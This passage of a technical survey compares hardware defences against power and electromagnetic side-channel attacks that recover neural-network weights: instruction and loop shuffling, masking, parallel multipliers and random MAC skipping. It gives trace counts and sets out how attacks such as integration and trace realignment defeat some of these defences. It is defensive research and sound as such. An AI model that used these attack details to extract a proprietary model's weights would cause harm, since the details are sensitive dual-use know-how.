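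For a buffer of N instructions and a program of M cycles, Narkthong and colleagues give Nᴹ as the ideal number of execution orders. This is too high even without dependencies between instructions, because the buffer empties at the end of the program. Five independent instructions and a buffer of four allow 4 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 96 orders, whereas the formula gives 1,024. Dependencies reduce the number further. When the basic version ran a small test network, it had only one instruction available to choose in 29% of cycles and all four in 8%. Adding branch prediction and two other optimisations changed these figures to 8% and 28%.

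Most of these orders differ in ways that do not matter to someone attacking the weights. Each addition to a neuron's running sum needs the previous sum, so ShuffleV cannot change the order in which the processor adds the products. It mainly shifts the timing of each MAC, which in the tests ranged from about 13 cycles early to 19 cycles late.

Narkthong and colleagues measured the FPGA's electromagnetic field while it computed a neuron with five weights. Without protection, the attack needed 150 to 670 traces to recover each weight. With ShuffleV, it narrowed each of the first four weights to five equally good candidates after 45,000 to 130,000 traces, and could not recover the fifth with a million traces. They explain that the first four were easier because the FPGA processed them soon after the trigger signal, before the timing had varied much.

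They did not report an integration attack, which is well suited to this kind of shuffling. If a MAC always falls within the same 33 cycles, an attack that sums the power over those cycles should need about 33 times as many traces as an attack on the unprotected chip, or about 22,000 for the fifth weight. In a longer program the timing differences could build up, so the attacker would have to realign the traces from time to time. But the attacker would not need to work out which weight is which, because the additions stay in order.

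ShuffleV can also insert dummy instructions, whose results the processor discards, at random intervals of up to 16 real instructions. With this option on, a million traces were not enough to recover any of the five weights. Dummy instructions alone give much weaker protection. Ibex already has a version of this feature, and Narkthong and colleagues defeated it by analysing only traces of similar length, needing 10,000 to 37,000 traces per weight.

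ShuffleV has a high overhead. It slowed the five-weight test by 13.7%, or by 41.8% with dummy instructions. Shuffling alone slowed six large image classifiers by 9% to 13%. ShuffleV also raised the energy per run of a small network by 14%, or by 22% with dummy instructions. A complete demonstration system needed 23% more lookup tables, the small blocks of logic that make up an FPGA. The processor core is only about half of that system, so the core itself grew by nearly 50%.

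### Shuffling loop iterations in blocks

In *PermuteV*, Narkthong and Xu returned to shuffling loops, as BlackJack does. Their circuit chooses a random starting point, then works through the loop in blocks of four or eight consecutive indices, with a new random order inside each block. For a loop of 16 steps with blocks of four and a starting point of 3, one possible order is:

5, 3, 6, 4 | 8, 10, 7, 9 | 14, 11, 12, 13 | 0, 15, 2, 1

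A block of B indices has B! internal orders. If B divides the loop length N, the number of possible orders is therefore

P = N × (B!)^(N/B)

For 16 weights, PermuteV allows about 5.3 million orders with blocks of four and 26 billion with blocks of eight, compared with BlackJack's 21 trillion. For a neuron with 250 inputs, the number of possible orders has 88 digits for PermuteV with blocks of four and 287 for BlackJack.

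PermuteV, however, does better by the measure that matters for CPA. Its random starting point makes every weight equally likely to fall in every slot, as a full permutation would, so it has no weak spot like BlackJack's first slot. PermuteV loses most of this advantage if the attacker can read the starting point from the trace, because each weight then has only four or eight possible slots.

PermuteV also avoids BlackJack's extra instruction for fetching an index. Its modified instructions add the shuffled index to an address as part of a normal calculation, and the branch at the end of the loop advances to the next index. The loop body contains seven instructions with or without shuffling. Narkthong and Xu extended a compiler to generate this code automatically for loops whose steps are independent or only add to a common sum. They call the slowdown negligible, which is plausible for long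 loops, but they infer this from the instruction count and give no measured running times.

The main test of PermuteV used a neuron with 16 weights. On the unprotected chip, the attack needed between 22 and 1,100 traces per weight. On PermuteV, an attacker who already knew all the earlier weights recovered ten of the 16 weights within a million traces when the block size was four, and four weights when it was eight. An attacker who had to find the weights one after another recovered only the first.

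The attack predicted the running sum in the original order, so it worked best where shuffling leaves that sum unchanged. With blocks of four, it recovered the fourth, eighth, twelfth and sixteenth weights. At the end of a block, the sum no longer depends on the order inside that block, and the starting point matches the original order in one run out of 16.

The first weight is a better test of the square law because its sum contains only one product. Recovering it took 213 traces without protection, so the law predicts 213 × 16², or about 55,000. The attack took 50,000 traces with blocks of four but only 5,238 with blocks of eight, about a tenth of the prediction. One possible cause is the test version's simple pseudorandom generator, which always started from the same seed.

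The attack might have recovered the other weights too if it had targeted individual products. PermuteV's code multiplies and adds in separate instructions, so each product passes through a register before it is added to the sum. If the products leak as clearly as the sums, the square law implies that recovering the hardest of the 16 weights would need about 280,000 traces, well below the million the researchers recorded. The experiment therefore shows that shuffling makes running sums a poor target, but it does not establish a safe number of traces.

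| | BlackJack | ShuffleV | PermuteV |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it shuffles | Loop indices, in 16 bins | Instructions, in a buffer of four | Loop indices, in blocks of four or eight |
| Possible orders of 16 products | 21 trillion | Additions keep their order | 5.3 million or 26 billion |
| Change to the software | New instructions in each loop | None | New compiler |
| Largest test of security | 1,000 traces, precomputed orders | 1 million traces, 5 weights | 1 million traces, 16 to 64 weights |
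| Extra area | 2.5% | 23% | 4% or 6% |
| Slowdown on networks | 0.56% on average, simulated | 9% to 13% | Not measured |

The area figures are not directly comparable, because BlackJack's is an estimate relative to a complete microcontroller, while the other two count lookup tables in a small demonstration system. Storage is a fairer basis for comparing the two loop shufflers. PermuteV with blocks of four added 80 one-bit storage cells, whereas each of BlackJack's four banks needs 320. PermuteV is probably the smaller design, and it hides the first weights of each bin much better.

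### How masking works

Shuffling hides when the chip handles a weight, while masking hides the weight's value. In the simplest form of masking, the device draws a random number r and splits a secret x into two shares, r and x ⊕ r, where ⊕ is XOR, which compares two numbers bit by bit and gives a 1 wherever they differ. If x is 0101 and r is 0011, the shares are 0011 and 0110. If the device draws 1110 as r in the next run, the shares are 1110 and 1011. Each share alone is a random number that reveals nothing about x, but XORing the two gives x back.

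The device must then calculate without ever combining the shares. XOR is easy, because the device can process the first shares of both numbers and then the second shares. AND, which gives 1 only if both bits are 1, is harder. If a = a₀ ⊕ a₁ and b = b₀ ⊕ b₁, the result needs all four combinations of shares:

a AND b = a₀b₀ ⊕ a₀b₁ ⊕ a₁b₀ ⊕ a₁b₁

The first two terms add up to a₀b, which depends on the secret b. A masked circuit therefore starts with a fresh random bit and adds the four terms to it one at a time, so every intermediate result stays random. The random bit and the final result become the two shares of the output.

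Two shares protect against ordinary CPA, but not against an attacker who combines measurements of both. A single secret bit shows why:

| Secret bit | Possible shares | Total number of 1s | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 and 0, or 1 and 1 | 0 or 2 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 and 1, or 1 and 0 | always 1 | 1 |

The average power is the same for both values, so an attack based on averages fails. But the spread differs, and a second-order attack exploits such differences. Using more shares makes this harder, because any d − 1 of d shares reveal nothing about the secret, so the attacker has to combine measurements of all d.

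Azouaoui, Bronchain and colleagues, in *Bitslice Masking and Improved Shuffling*, give a lower limit for the number of traces:

n ≥ c / (I₁ × I₂ × … × I_d)

Here c is a small constant, and each I is the amount of information that a trace reveals about one share. If a trace reveals 0.01 bits about each share, the limit is 100c for one share, 10,000c for two and 1,000,000c for three. The limit grows exponentially with the number of shares, whereas shuffling multiplies the number of traces by a fixed factor. But masking needs noise, because adding shares would hardly help if each trace revealed nearly everything about every share.

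### The cost of a masked network

*Guarding Machine Learning Hardware Against Physical Side-Channel Attacks* describes a fully masked neural network on an FPGA. It recognises handwritten digits and has 784 inputs and three hidden layers of about 1,000 neurons each. The weights are only +1 or −1, so the first layer needs no real multiplier. The network still needs adders, and masking them takes a lot of extra hardware and randomness. Each carry from one bit to the next requires three AND operations, each of which needs its own random bit and registers. Without the registers, signals arriving at slightly different times could briefly combine two shares and expose the secret.

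In the first version, a masked addition took 100 cycles. Dubey and colleagues kept the adder busy by working on 101 neurons in turn, so a complete run took only about 3% longer than without masking. This required storage for 101 unfinished sums. A faster adder cut the waiting time to about 31 cycles and reduced the storage needed. The overhead, measured as area multiplied by running time, fell from 5.4 times to 4.7 times. In software on a Cortex-M0+, masking would mainly increase running time, since the processor has no spare hardware for the extra operations.

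Dubey and colleagues then ran statistical leakage tests on up to two million traces, which took a week to record. The masked design passed except in the first layer, where the tests detected the input pixels, which the attacker already knows. A second-order test of the complete network found no leakage in a million traces, but a test of 32 copies of the masked AND circuit found a clear leak within 500,000 traces, as theory predicts for masking with two shares.

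One design adds a random start index for the neurons in each layer to make second-order attacks harder. This takes only 16 more lookup tables in a design of nearly 9,000. Its designers used the square law to estimate that an attack on a layer of 1,024 neurons then needs about a million times as many traces. That estimate overstates the protection against an attacker who adds up the power measurements across the time slots or can read the start index.

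Dubey and colleagues also considered an attacker who converts each trace into a frequency spectrum. Shuffling changes when an operation happens but not necessarily which frequencies it produces, so the conversion could undo much of shuffling's effect. They found no leak in the spectra of two million traces because their design also masks the values, which BlackJack does not do.

They argue that a neural network needs less protection than an encryption key. An attacker can copy some networks of this size with a few million queries, using only their inputs and outputs, so there is little point in resisting power attacks for much longer than that. This standard is sensible for networks that can be copied through queries, but it would leave power analysis as the easiest way to copy others.

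### When combining the two helps

Masking and shuffling work well together because shuffling adds uncertainty to each measurement and masking amplifies its effect. The benefit of combining them depends on what the device shuffles. Suppose it has 16 independent operations, each on a secret split into two shares. The usual method picks an operation at random and processes both of its shares in succession. An attacker who locates one share in a trace has also located the other, so shuffling multiplies the number of traces needed by only 16.

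Azouaoui and colleagues proposed processing all the first shares in one random order and all the second shares in another. The attacker must then find the target twice, so the factor rises from 16 to 16² = 256. For η operations and d shares, the factor is ηᵈ instead of η. These factors apply to the best possible attack, which uses every slot. For an attack on a single slot, the starting factor is 16² rather than 16.

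The extra orders take time and random numbers, which the device could use for another share instead. Azouaoui and colleagues compared the options by timing masked AND operations on a Cortex-M3 and calculating the security of each version. The usual method of shuffling was at best slightly better than masking alone. Their new method was worthwhile when random numbers were slow to generate, many operations were independent, and the noise was moderate but sufficient. With few operations, fast random number generation or a lot of noise, adding more shares was often better. Neural networks have thousands of independent operations, which should favour combining shuffling with masking, although these experiments did not test the combination on a network.

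All of these gains depend on noise hiding the random order. Azouaoui and colleagues found that on a real Cortex-M3, an attacker who had practised on the chip could read the order so well that shuffling four operations gave no protection. Shuffling 16 operations reduced the information the attacker got about each share by only 8%. For eight shares, that would roughly double the number of traces an attack needs, whereas the theory for a noisy chip gives a factor of 16⁸, or about 4 billion.

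The attacker in this test was unusually strong and knew the random orders during practice. The program also read its orders from memory, which BlackJack avoids. Even so, Azouaoui and colleagues conclude that a device without enough noise for one defence generally does not have enough for the other, which contradicts a common hope that shuffling can protect chips with too little noise for masking. Attacks on unprotected Cortex-M0 and M4 chips succeed with about a hundred to a few hundred traces, so this is a serious concern for BlackJack's intended hardware. The researchers suggest that makers of secure microcontrollers build in a minimum level of noise.

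### Chips that calculate in parallel

A chip with many multipliers may need neither shuffling nor masking against ordinary power analysis. *Influence of Parallelism in Vector-Multiplication Units on Correlation Power Analysis* examines circuits in which several units multiply the same input by different weights at once. In noise-free simulations, wrong weights began to score higher than the right one at about 15 units. On an FPGA, the attack failed with eight units and 100,000 traces.

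Recording more traces may not solve this problem, because all the units receive the same input and the other units' power use rises and falls with the target's. The attacker therefore measures a mixture of several products, and the weight that best fits the measurements may not belong to any unit. If the other units processed unrelated inputs, their power use would act as random noise and average out over many traces.

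Brosch, Probst and colleagues therefore recommend shuffling or masking for accelerators that perform fewer than 15 calculations at once. Above that number, shuffling adds little protection against attacks on the total power use, and there are fewer slots to shuffle operations between. Eight units would reduce the 36,000 slots in the keyword network's first layer to 4,500, and operations that share a slot cannot change places. The Cortex-M0+ has a single multiplier, so it clearly needs a defence.

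The limit does not apply to an attacker who can pick out individual units with a small electromagnetic probe. BarraCUDA's partial success against graphics processors also suggests that 15 units are not a general guarantee. Brosch and colleagues still consider masking useful for chips that face such attackers, and shuffling too if some operations run in sequence.

### Skipping operations at random

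MACPruning, which Ding and colleagues proposed in 2025, is designed to reduce computation rather than add to it. It divides the first layer's inputs into important and unimportant by their effect on accuracy, and on each run it randomly skips some of the unimportant MACs. This moves the remaining operations to different points in the trace and prevents the attacker from knowing which products the running sum contains. In theory, the number of traces needed for an attack grows exponentially.

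*Double Strike* describes a successful attack on this defence. Ding and colleagues had not released their program, so Casalino and colleagues wrote their own version from the published description and ran it on a Cortex-M4. With 50,000 traces, ordinary CPA recovered only three of the 25 important weights they targeted. But skipped and completed MACs look different in a power trace, so the attackers could sort the operations and realign them. They then recovered 24 of the 25 with fewer than 50,000 traces, about as easily as on an unprotected chip. They also recovered the unimportant weights they targeted, because each leaked during the important MAC that followed it.

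Part of the weakness came from branches in the program, which a more careful version could remove. Casalino and colleagues argue that removing them would not be enough, because the important operations would still be the only ones that run every time. An attacker could find them by comparing many traces. Shuffling does not have this flaw, because a shuffled device performs every MAC on every run.
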